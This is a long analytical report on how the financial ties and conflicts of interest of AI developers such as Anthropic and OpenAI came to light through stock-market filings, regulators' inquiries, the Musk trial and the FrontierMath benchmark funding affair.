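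The contract limits Amazon to 12% of Anthropic, but Amazon can waive the limit. It therefore protects Anthropic very little, though Amazon may want to stay below some threshold for regulatory or accounting reasons. Google has a similar limit of 14.99%, which it can also waive.

The 12% limit and the 14.7% that Amazon owned after the listing are probably based on different share counts. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion counting existing shares and $1.5 trillion fully diluted, so 14.7% of existing shares is roughly 11% of the fully diluted count. If the 12% limit refers to the fully diluted count, Amazon was still below it.

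Anthropic reported a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion was a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If an investor lends $1 billion and can take shares instead, and those shares come to be worth $5 billion, accounting rules treat the company as owing much more, even though no cash has left it. The headline loss alone could suggest that Anthropic was close to collapse, although it had made its first quarterly operating profit.

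The filing also matches Anthropic's April announcement about Amazon. By October, Amazon had up to $15 billion still to invest, the amount that remained of the sums announced.

The exhibits show that Amazon's later investment is tied to computing capacity, and that Google can tie $30 billion to Anthropic's revenue. About $20 billion of Google's money was still outstanding in October. So the worry that a safety delay could cost Anthropic investment as well as sales is justified, at least for Google's investment.

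The size of this effect is unclear because Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets. It also blacked out the capacity units tied to Amazon's money, the price of chips and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. SEC rules allow this only for information that the company treats as private and that is not material, meaning not important to investors. Investors may well not need the targets, since Anthropic has been growing very quickly and could be far above them, but outsiders need them to judge how much pressure a pause would put on Anthropic.

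| Subject | What Anthropic had announced | What the filing added |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's stake | "Minority" | About 9%, plus notes convertible into about 11% |
| Amazon's later money | Up to $20 billion "in the future" | A link to computing capacity, with the units blacked out |
| Google's later money | Performance targets, in a statement to Bloomberg | A link to revenue, with the targets blacked out |
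| Purchases from Microsoft | $30 billion | $44.9 billion |
| Trust agreement | A summary | The agreement itself, as an exhibit |
| Founders' votes | No special share | 50.1% of general votes |

### The founders' share

Just before the listing, Anthropic issued a single Class F share to Founder LLC, a company that belongs to the seven co-founders. The share has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many ordinary shares Anthropic sells later.

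Each co-founder has one vote inside Founder LLC. If a majority of them cannot agree, the share's votes generally follow the proportions in which the ordinary shareholders voted, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Four of the seven co-founders can therefore decide most shareholder votes. Based on the figures in *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express), the seven together held about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, and any four of them own only about 5% of the company on a fully diluted basis.

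Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can also permanently vote the Anthropic shares owned by two charities, which have given him irrevocable proxies. Giving shares to charity normally reduces a founder's influence, but these proxies prevent that.

Defenders of founder control say it protects Anthropic from shareholders who want quick profits. The Reuters account of the leaked draft, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, quotes the company describing its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true, and they have stayed together since leaving OpenAI. But they are also among the people who would gain most from a higher share price, even after giving away the 80% of their wealth they have pledged.

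Anthropic's seven founders have already sold some shares. When it announced the price, Anthropic (2026) said that "certain selling stockholders" were selling 23.6 million of the shares on offer. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) identified them as the founders. At $83 a share, they received almost $2 billion before costs. This is a small part of their holdings, and some of it may go to charity.

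The filing also discloses executives' pay. Dario Amodei's 2025 package was worth about $18 million, including a salary of $654,167, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. It also included $2.75 million for personal security and $1.15 million from a share buyback. At the end of the year, he and Daniela Amodei each held 1.7 million stock awards that could vest only if the listing went ahead. This condition is common at private companies, but it gave them both a personal reason to want a listing. Each person's awards were worth around $30 million at the end of 2025 and about $143 million at the listing price.

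### When insiders can overrule the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects four of the seven directors through its own special share. In theory this gives it control of the board, but that control was less clear shortly before the filing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one of the trust's four seats as vacant in early October. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, and the chief executive could break a tie.

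Outside investors then elected one of the three other directors. The founders' share now normally decides all three seats, so the listing moved control of that seat from investors to the founders, not to the trust. Anthropic states in the filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

The investors' power to override the trust, which Fortune (2026) called a "kill switch" in June, had been among the least clear parts of Anthropic's structure. In October, loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. Anthropic has now published that agreement as an exhibit, two years after forum members asked for its publication.

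Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees vote through a new class of share, Class E. Each person's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares they have pledged to charity, and an employee who leaves for a competitor loses those votes.

This seems better than an override by outside investors, because employees who have pledged shares to charity gain nothing personally when those shares rise. The causes they support do gain, though, and some are likely to be AI safety organisations that assess Anthropic. The founders also run the company that the trust is meant to supervise. If the trustees replaced directors to stop a release, the founders would be the people most likely to object, and they would already hold half of what they needed to overrule the trustees. Requiring employees' support is a real check on the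 founders when the staff are split, but it would be much weaker if nearly everyone inside Anthropic disagreed with the trustees.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also sits on the board committee that handles nominations and governance, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for this work. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust it created to add independent oversight has power over the board.

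The founders' control will end once most of them have left and their special share disappears. The board will then divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, which would make a quick takeover difficult. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

### Anthropic's warnings about conflicts of interest

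In the leaked draft, Anthropic warned that its reliance on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest" and could reduce its access to computing power. In the public filing, it described the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warned that they can see its prices and commercial terms and might favour their own models. It also said its ties to them had attracted antitrust scrutiny and that moving its work to other suppliers would be costly and slow.

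Companies list every risk they can think of in an S-1, because a warning helps them defend themselves if an investor sues. A risk factor is therefore weak evidence that the company expects trouble. These warnings are somewhat more informative than most because they contain specific facts, such as that Amazon knows what Anthropic charges while selling models of its own.

The warnings are also about harm to Anthropic's business. They give investors reason to fear that Amazon might withhold chips, but much less reason to ask whether Anthropic might release a model too early to meet Google's revenue targets. On safety, Anthropic warned investors in the draft of the opposite risk, that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with shareholders' financial interests in the short or long term.

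Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He reads Anthropic as unwilling to slow down on its own because it believes the whole industry would have to do so together. Anthropic also tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not use AI to speed up AI development. METR has expressed concern about the risks of this acceleration.

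Anthropic wrote the S-1 to sell shares, with lawyers checking every line, and had good reason to sound like a normal company. The S-1 therefore isn't good evidence of what Anthropic really believes or that its safety documents are for show. The contracts in the exhibits are stronger evidence about the pressures on the company, since the parties agreed to them before the public could read them.

### What is still missing

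Spending on safety research is the most obvious gap. Accounting rules require a company to report its research costs, but not to separate safety research from research that makes models more capable. Anthropic does not appear to have published its safety budget or the share of its computing power that safety research receives. It does report the total cost of compute and infrastructure, which was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. If safety research had used 1% of that, it would have cost about $90 million in six months, and at 10% nearly $900 million. Both would be large sums for a research field, but they would imply very different priorities.

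Even an honest figure for safety spending would be hard to interpret. In the draft, Anthropic described capability and safety as "mutually reinforcing", and work on getting a model to follow instructions can serve both. Charities have a simpler requirement, which is to report the cost of their three largest programmes on Form 990. Readers of FAR.AI's return can therefore see how much it spends on the work it describes, while Anthropic's investors have only a total.

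Stock-market filings also don't show Anthropic's payments to outside evaluators. A $1 million contract is far too small to matter to investors next to $895 billion of commitments, and so is the free access that Anthropic gives to METR. The evaluators' tax returns don't show these arrangements either, since they combine fees from all clients and omit free services.

Stock-market filings can also leave out old deals. The public S-1 does not detail Google's first purchase, for $300 million, so Bloomberg's figure of 6.6% for Google's stake before the listing is a minimum. The omission may be due to the disclosure rules, which reach back only a few years.

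The filing also introduces a fund that could create a new commercial tie for AI safety groups. Kahawatungu reports that 5% of Anthropic's shares will go to this "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund". At the listing price, the stake would be worth $55 billion to $75 billion, depending on whether the 5% refers to existing or fully diluted shares. According to Mowshowitz, the shares will carry no votes while the fund holds them. But if the fund supported AI safety groups, it could quickly become one of their largest donors, and its ability to give would depend on Anthropic's share price.

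As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter and an audited report every year. Its executives must report most trades in its shares within two business days, so outsiders will quickly learn of any further sales by Dario or Daniela Amodei.

OpenAI's S-1 remains confidential, and the company has put off its listing until 2027. A public version would have to include audited accounts and any related-party transactions above the SEC's threshold, which could cover deals with companies that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in. It should also give the size of the OpenAI Foundation's warrant and the cap on payments to Microsoft, unless OpenAI can persuade the SEC that they are not material. Until the S-1 is public, the Foundation's yearly tax return is the main document about OpenAI's finances that the law requires it to publish.

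## What regulators and courts have forced into the open

A company that files an S-1 can still black out contract terms it considers private. Competition authorities, state attorneys general and the opposing side in a lawsuit can demand those terms in full, along with the emails and board papers that explain why the company agreed to them. Executives may also have to answer questions under oath. The company often keeps some say over how much of this becomes public.

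### The FTC's study of the cloud partnerships

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions about their business, management and relations with other companies, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC used this power on Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for their partnership agreements, internal documents on the reasons for them, details of any rights over governance or product releases, and analysis of the effect on competition. The companies sent material until September 2024, and the staff report came out in January 2025. The commissioners voted to release it, although Ferguson (2025) objected to part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

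FTC staff collected these press figures on the three partnerships:

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported promise to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to Amazon's second $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

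Anthropic had apparently promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in Anthropic. One cloud company had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud commitment were separate deals made by separate teams, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. A cloud company also calculated that it could recover its building costs if its partner ran out of money, by reselling the computing capacity or using it itself.

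An investor that also sells computing to an AI developer gains from the developer's spending on it, whatever happens to the developer's shares. The investor would lose sales if the developer paused training for safety reasons, even if the pause benefited the developer.

The partnerships also let the cloud companies profit from their partners' success. In internal papers, some of the companies recognised that the cloud company might one day buy its partner outright, though others were less keen on the idea. Press reports had described revenue sharing in all three partnerships, and internal documents confirmed at least part of this.

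At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. At least one developer could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. That restriction matters for safety because a developer might want to try a model on its own platform first, where it can watch for misuse more closely. A cloud company also planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

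The FTC had to hide confidential details, so its staff rarely say which partnership they mean, but readers can sometimes narrow it down. Two of the three partnerships were Anthropic's, with Amazon and Google, so anything staff found in "multiple" partnerships must have been true of at least one of those two. Staff found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods or source code, in some cases with rights to test or sell it. Anthropic must therefore have granted some access of this kind, though probably much less than OpenAI gave Microsoft.

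### Britain's test of "material influence"

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can review a minority investment as a merger if the investor gains "material influence", the lowest level of control that counts under British merger law. An investor has material influence if it can materially affect how a company behaves in the market, including its strategy. This influence usually comes from votes and board seats, but supply contracts, the investor's expertise or the company's dependence on its money can also be enough. For instance, a lender might have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company changed course.

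In 2024, the deal also had to be big enough, meaning that the target's British revenue exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in Britain. The CMA could order an in-depth inquiry only if a deal passed both parts of the test and might substantially reduce competition.

The CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic because the deal fell below the size thresholds for a merger review (*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million, and the CMA found no product for which the two companies had a combined UK share of 25%. It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon consistently denied.

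In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat. It had a right to consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights and might have different interests. The CMA also read a large volume of internal documents and found that the two companies were in frequent contact, mostly about technical matters, but saw no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google.

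The CMA reached this finding partly because Anthropic bought computing power from both Google and Amazon, and so did not depend on one supplier. That reasoning is fair for Google, but Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider and had invested more. The CMA cleared Google but left the question open for Amazon, which had the stronger hold on Anthropic.

Anthropic's British revenue is probably now large enough for the CMA to review such a deal. Anthropic's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so if Britain supplied just 1% of it, that would be $163 million in six months. That is above the threshold, even though Parliament has raised it to £100 million. But the CMA normally has only four months to act after a deal closes or becomes public, so it would probably need a new deal to examine.

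The decisions made public some terms that Anthropic had not announced. Google's consultation right was in a side letter, a private agreement alongside the main contract, first signed in October 2022. The CMA learned of the letter only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry. Amazon had similar rights, and a non-exclusive licence to use Anthropic's models in its own services. In its 2023 announcement about Amazon, Anthropic said its governance would not change. This was accurate, but the announcement did not indicate that Amazon could formally advise Anthropic's management.

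At the companies' request, the CMA redacted Google's percentage stake, the share of computing power that came from each supplier, Anthropic's revenue, and several rights in their entirety. The redactions were not quite consistent. In its two-page summary of the Amazon decision, the CMA described Amazon's right to hear first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer, but it redacted that right in the full text, published in October.

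### The attorneys general and OpenAI

OpenAI could not safely restructure in October 2025 without the agreement of two state attorneys general. Its nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and both states charge their attorney general with protecting charitable assets. Either could have sued to stop the deal, so both were able to examine it and bargain over its terms.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published a statement that she did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, subject to conditions. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, which is much stricter than ordinary public benefit corporation law. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes, up to halting a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Jennings also required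 advance notice of significant governance changes. The conditions include OpenAI's promise to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board, so that promise was not simply voluntary.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a separate agreement with OpenAI, which included a commitment that the company would stay in the state.

These conditions address safety more directly than the competition authorities' actions did, because OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make advanced AI benefit humanity. However, the rule on directors' motives may be hard to enforce. OpenAI has long argued that commercial success pays for its mission, so a director who wanted to release a model for the revenue could sincerely say that the release serves the mission. It is easier to check whether the committee has used its power to stop a release, but the public may not hear about releases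 that it delayed, or that it considered stopping and allowed.

The attorneys general published the terms OpenAI agreed to but not the evidence they had examined, so outsiders can't check whether the nonprofit received a fair share of the new company for what it gave up.

### Google's share of Anthropic

The percentage that the CMA redacted became public about three months later through an American court case. The US Justice Department had sued Google over its dominance in online search, and at one point proposed making it sell its stakes in AI companies. The New York Times obtained filings that Anthropic had submitted in the case and reported in March 2025 that they showed Google owned 14% of Anthropic (quoted in Gruber 2026).

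DatacenterDynamics reported that Google could own no more than 15% of Anthropic, had no voting rights, board seats or board observers, and was due to lend the company another $750 million through convertible debt that September. Anthropic's S-1 later showed that Google could waive the 15% limit, which readers could reasonably have taken as firm.

The court may not have forced this disclosure. Siegler's *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* reports that the official documents were redacted and that Anthropic's lawyers sent the Times an unredacted version. Anthropic stood to gain from publicity, since a 14% holding with no votes looks much less threatening than a secret one of unknown size. The filings also appear to omit the consultation rights that the CMA had described, and including them would have made the holding look more threatening.

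### Elon Musk's case against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and others had breached a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a money-making business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He sought $150 billion in damages and wanted Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, removed. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

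Musk owns a rival AI company, and his lawyers chose which documents to show. But many of the documents were written at the time, and witnesses confirmed the main figures under oath, so the facts are more reliable than his lawyers' interpretation of them.

Altman has no direct shareholding in OpenAI, but he may gain from its deals through his stakes in other companies. One exhibit listed nine companies in which he had a stake and which had done business with OpenAI. His stakes in them were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion Energy, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing.

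Helion has no revenue, so its value depends on what investors expect it to earn, and a promise from OpenAI to buy its power could raise those expectations. Altman testified that he "recused" himself on both sides of the 2024 agreement between the two companies and did not sign it. But he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. GovAI's rule for strong conflicts would probably have ruled this out, because it also bars people from giving opinions that could bias a decision.

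The word "recusal" fits the Reddit deal even less well. Musk's lawyer said that Altman had led the talks on OpenAI's 2024 content partnership with Reddit, which GeekWire puts at $200 million. Altman's stake in Reddit was worth more than $600 million when the company listed that year, so a 10% rise in its share price would have earned him about $60 million. He called the arrangement a "standard corporate recusal" because the board approved the final terms and other people were in the room, but he was in the room too. Board approval is a safeguard, but the directors could judge only the terms that Altman brought them, and would not have seen what he might have refused or asked for.

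He seems to have had little to gain from at least one deal on the list. OpenAI's computing deal with the chipmaker Cerebras was worth $10 billion, but his stake in the company was worth $3.2 million, which is small for him.

Brockman's interests were less well known. He testified that his OpenAI stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). That is more than the $25 billion the OpenAI Foundation has committed to its charitable work. He also held shares in Helion and the chipmaker Cerebras, including while OpenAI was discussing buying Cerebras.

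In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a share of the Altman family's investment office, then worth $10 million. Musk's financial adviser warned at the time that this would give Brockman "greater allegiance to Sam". Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers also produced Brockman's journal from that year, in which he asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The journal entry doesn't prove that he made any decision for money. The gift is more troubling, because both men were running a charity at the time and the public did not know about it.

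### What Microsoft expected and how it used its influence

The trial gave outsiders a much better idea of the old limit on Microsoft's profits. In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent the company's board a memo that projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion, according to GeekWire. Citing press reports, FTC staff had already given the same figure as the cap on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits. A footnote in the memo described a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion after four increases and about $570 billion after ten. A cap growing at that rate would have left the nonprofit much less of any extraordinary gains than a fixed cap.

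Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, pointed out that Microsoft's return on its investment in OpenAI could just as easily have been zero. This is a fair answer to the charge of greed, since few others were offering OpenAI that much money at the time, but it doesn't settle how much of the profit a charity should have given up.

Nadella was also questioned about OpenAI's board. After the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, Altman and others at OpenAI asked Nadella about possible new directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Their names were blacked out in earlier public versions of the messages. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. Nadella said the board could have ignored him, and nothing in his testimony suggests otherwise.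 Microsoft had no vote on who governed the nonprofit, but its chief executive still gave an opinion on each name.

Weiss argues that whoever supplies a start-up's money and computing power has influence without votes. That argument fits this episode well and explains why the CMA looked beyond votes. In 2023, OpenAI's published structure showed a nonprofit board that chose its own members.

Nadella also said he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants it had made or research it had produced. There may have been some he did not know about. If the nonprofit had no full-time employees, its directors had to rely on the company's staff for information about the company they were supposed to control.

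### How the trial ended

The evidence did not lead to a ruling on any of these interests. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not answer the other questions on the verdict form (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, Daily Journal, 2026). The limit was three years (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims (*Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, OPB, 2026). OpenAI therefore won without a court deciding whether its restructuring had betrayed its charitable purpose.

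In the second phase of the litigation, which is ongoing, Musk and his company xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition, partly by restricting OpenAI's investors from backing rivals and by giving Microsoft exclusive rights. The judge has expressed doubts about these claims because competition in AI is so fierce, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an article in Chinese from August 2026. She also appointed a mediator. The terms that OpenAI set for its investors could become public if the case goes to trial, but probably won't if the parties settle in mediation, which is confidential.

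The disclosures had effects outside the courtroom. The day Altman's list of investments appeared, ten Republican attorneys general asked the SEC to look closely at OpenAI's papers before any stock-market listing. A House committee had asked Altman about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies the week before.

### Whether the new state laws cover ownership

Two state laws on advanced AI require large developers to publish information regularly, even when there is no lawsuit or inquiry. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly about safety. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to disclose who owns them, what they paid an evaluator or what free access they gave it. They may redact trade secrets, but must describe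 and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the unredacted version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to register with the state. The registration appears to cover a developer's address, contacts and main owners. That could matter most for OpenAI, which is not yet publicly traded and has not named the holders of 47% of its shares. But registrations aren't automatically public, and a list of owners would still omit voting rights, licences and compute commitments.

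### Late answers to other questions

Many of these facts were years old when outsiders learned of them:

| Fact | When it happened | When it came out | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman gave Brockman a share of his family office | 2017 | May 2026 | Musk trial |
| Google and Anthropic first signed their side letter | October 2022 | December 2024 | CMA decision |
| Altman asked OpenAI's board to consider Helion | Late 2022 | May 2026 | Musk trial |
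| Smith projected Microsoft's return | January 2023 | May 2026 | Musk trial |

The FTC was quicker, publishing its report four months after the companies' last submissions, but its findings were also soon out of date. The report put Anthropic's cloud commitments at a few billion dollars each to Amazon and Google. Less than two years later, Anthropic's S-1 listed minimum commitments more than 25 times as large.

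The officials also asked mostly about matters other than safety, and none of the FTC's five groups of questions covered it. The CMA wanted to know whether Google could steer Anthropic's commercial policy, so it had no reason to look for cases in which Anthropic had weighed a safety decision against an investor's interests, though the documents it read might well have contained some. Its finding that Google lacked material influence is reassuring about Google's formal power in 2024, but it is little evidence either way on whether Anthropic's own need for revenue affects its judgement.

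The FTC, the CMA and the Oakland court have looked only at the largest companies. They examined contracts among developers, executives and cloud companies, but not the contracts that evaluators sign with developers or the records of the funders who pay for much of AI safety research.

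## What insiders and journalists have uncovered

Contracts between developers and research groups or evaluators rarely become public. One exception is Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI to make FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its main terms came out in January 2025, after a contractor on the project complained on an online forum. Much of what outsiders know about Sam Altman's investments also first came from people close to OpenAI who talked to reporters, and court evidence later confirmed part of it.

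### How OpenAI's part in FrontierMath came out

Epoch AI launched the math benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems, which were all new and unpublished so that a model could not score well by remembering answers from its training data. The best models solved fewer than 2% of them. Most contributors believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, according to a contractor's account in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

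On 20 December, OpenAI presented its new reasoning model, o3, and reported a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI posted the fifth version of its paper the same day, adding the sentence "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Readers could not tell from this whether OpenAI had given money, advice or computing power, or what it had received in return.

The omission was easy to prove because the site where Epoch AI had posted the paper keeps every version with its date. The first four versions did not acknowledge any support from OpenAI. Epoch AI added the acknowledgement in the fifth, six weeks after the first and about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream about o3. The versions did not show why Epoch AI had waited, but the contractor correctly guessed from the timing that it had agreed not to disclose the support until o3 came out.

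In the January 2025 post, the contractor also disclosed details that were in no public document. The mathematicians had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, but many of them did not know who was paying. The contractor also reported second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers and used them to check its models. OpenAI did have most of them. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, denied that the company had used them to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, and the contractor conceded that the rumour had been misleading if this was true.

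Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised in a reply to the post and said the contract had stopped Epoch AI from disclosing the funding earlier. The story reached the press within days. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, reported that OpenAI had not answered a question about whether it used its access in training o3. The critic Gary Marcus, whom the headline quotes, thought OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was.

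Epoch AI then set out the main terms in a public statement. The facts had arrived in stages:

| Date | What the public could learn | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The benchmark and the models' low scores | OpenAI's involvement |
| 20 December 2024 | That OpenAI had given "support" | Payment, ownership and access to answers |
| January 2025, Besiroglu's reply | That OpenAI had paid, had many of the problems and solutions, and had promised verbally not to train on them | Ownership and the number of problems |
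| January 2025, Epoch AI's statement | OpenAI's ownership of 300 problems, and the rules on access and disclosure | The price |
| June 2025 | That Epoch AI had told only those contributors who asked | The price |

One forum member used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. Epoch AI's funding page still lists no amount for OpenAI.

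### What the contract allowed

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it receives only the problems. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the full set and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot.

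Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement in FrontierMath. It asked before the November launch and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. This requirement let OpenAI choose when the public would learn about the tie. Journalists and researchers treated FrontierMath as independent of AI developers for six weeks, and then OpenAI announced a record score on it.

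Epoch AI says the agreement allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that its communication with them should have been "more systematic and transparent". Its failure to tell them was therefore its own choice or oversight, although Besiroglu's first explanation had put more weight on the agreement.

Some contributors might have refused to take part had they known who was funding the project. One mathematician wrote on the forum that it had been fairly obvious from the start that the project had an industry sponsor, most likely OpenAI. This person thought the project would advance AI capabilities more, relative to safety, than their other research would, and drafted an email withdrawing from it but never sent it. Others did not suspect an industry sponsor and so had no reason to ask about one, though they would have got an answer if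 they had.

The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Putting it in writing would have made it easier to enforce, but as another contributor pointed out, outsiders would still have had trouble checking it. The promise also didn't stop a developer that has the answers from testing each trial version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. The developer would then learn which methods work, even though the model never sees the answers. McAleese's denial covers this use for o1 and o3. It is plausible, since only about three months passed between the start of work on the problems and the o3 announcement, but it does not cover later models.

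Rute (2025), an AI researcher who warned readers of his own conflicts of interest, thought people were assuming the affair was much worse than it was. Developers already had access to other benchmarks, and the public loosely trusted them not to train on those. This is a good reply to the suspicion of cheating but a weaker one to the complaint about unequal access, because any developer can practise on a public benchmark, whereas only OpenAI had the FrontierMath answers.

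The holdout set meant to settle such doubts was unfinished when Epoch AI first mentioned it. Besiroglu wrote that the set "enables us to independently verify" models' capabilities. At about the same time, Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, wrote that Epoch AI was still developing the set and could not vouch for OpenAI's score until it had tested the model. Besiroglu also called the set unseen by OpenAI, although OpenAI was going to see the problems but not the solutions.

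A set of 50 problems is also small. A model that can solve 25% of such problems overall could easily score anywhere from about 13% to 37% on 50 of them by chance. The holdout set could therefore reveal that a model had memorised the other answers, because its score would drop sharply, but it would probably not reveal a modest advantage.

### Whether independent tests supported OpenAI's score

Epoch AI published its own results for o3 on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The version OpenAI had just released scored around 10%, well under half the December figure.

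OpenAI said the released model was "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. Epoch AI thought OpenAI might have scored higher because it used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. Epoch AI's test had 290 problems, while an earlier version of the benchmark had 180. The selection alone cannot explain the whole gap between 25% and 10%. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the older 180, the released model would have scored only 16% on those.

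More computing power probably explains most of the difference. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said in December that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model work on each problem for much longer or in many parallel attempts. That higher score got the attention, but OpenAI's December results also included a lower one, in line with what Epoch AI later found, according to a TechCrunch report that Business Ghana republished.

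Epoch AI's test confirmed the lower figure but did not verify the higher one, because it used a different version of the model from the one that got the December score. The result is also some evidence against the worst suspicion, that the model had memorised the answers, since it would then presumably have scored much higher than 10%.

Epoch AI compared developers' reported scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with results from its own tests of models released between 2023 and 2025. Most scores agreed closely, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement was rare. However, this comparison would not detect training on the test questions, because they are public and a developer that had trained on them would get an inflated score in both its own test and Epoch AI's.

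FrontierMath also had errors with no obvious link to its funding. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the 350 it had at the time, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Every earlier score, including both of o3's, came from the flawed set. Secrecy may have delayed the corrections, because few outsiders could check the problems. But Epoch AI would have had to keep most of them secret whoever funded the benchmark, because developers could otherwise have trained on them.

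### What Epoch AI changed

In its January statement, Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also wrote to existing contributors individually. Five months later, its director, Jaime Sevilla, went further in *What is Epoch?* (2025). He said Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks, name their funders on release, and give all AI companies equal access, either by publishing the problems or by charging any company a fee on set terms.

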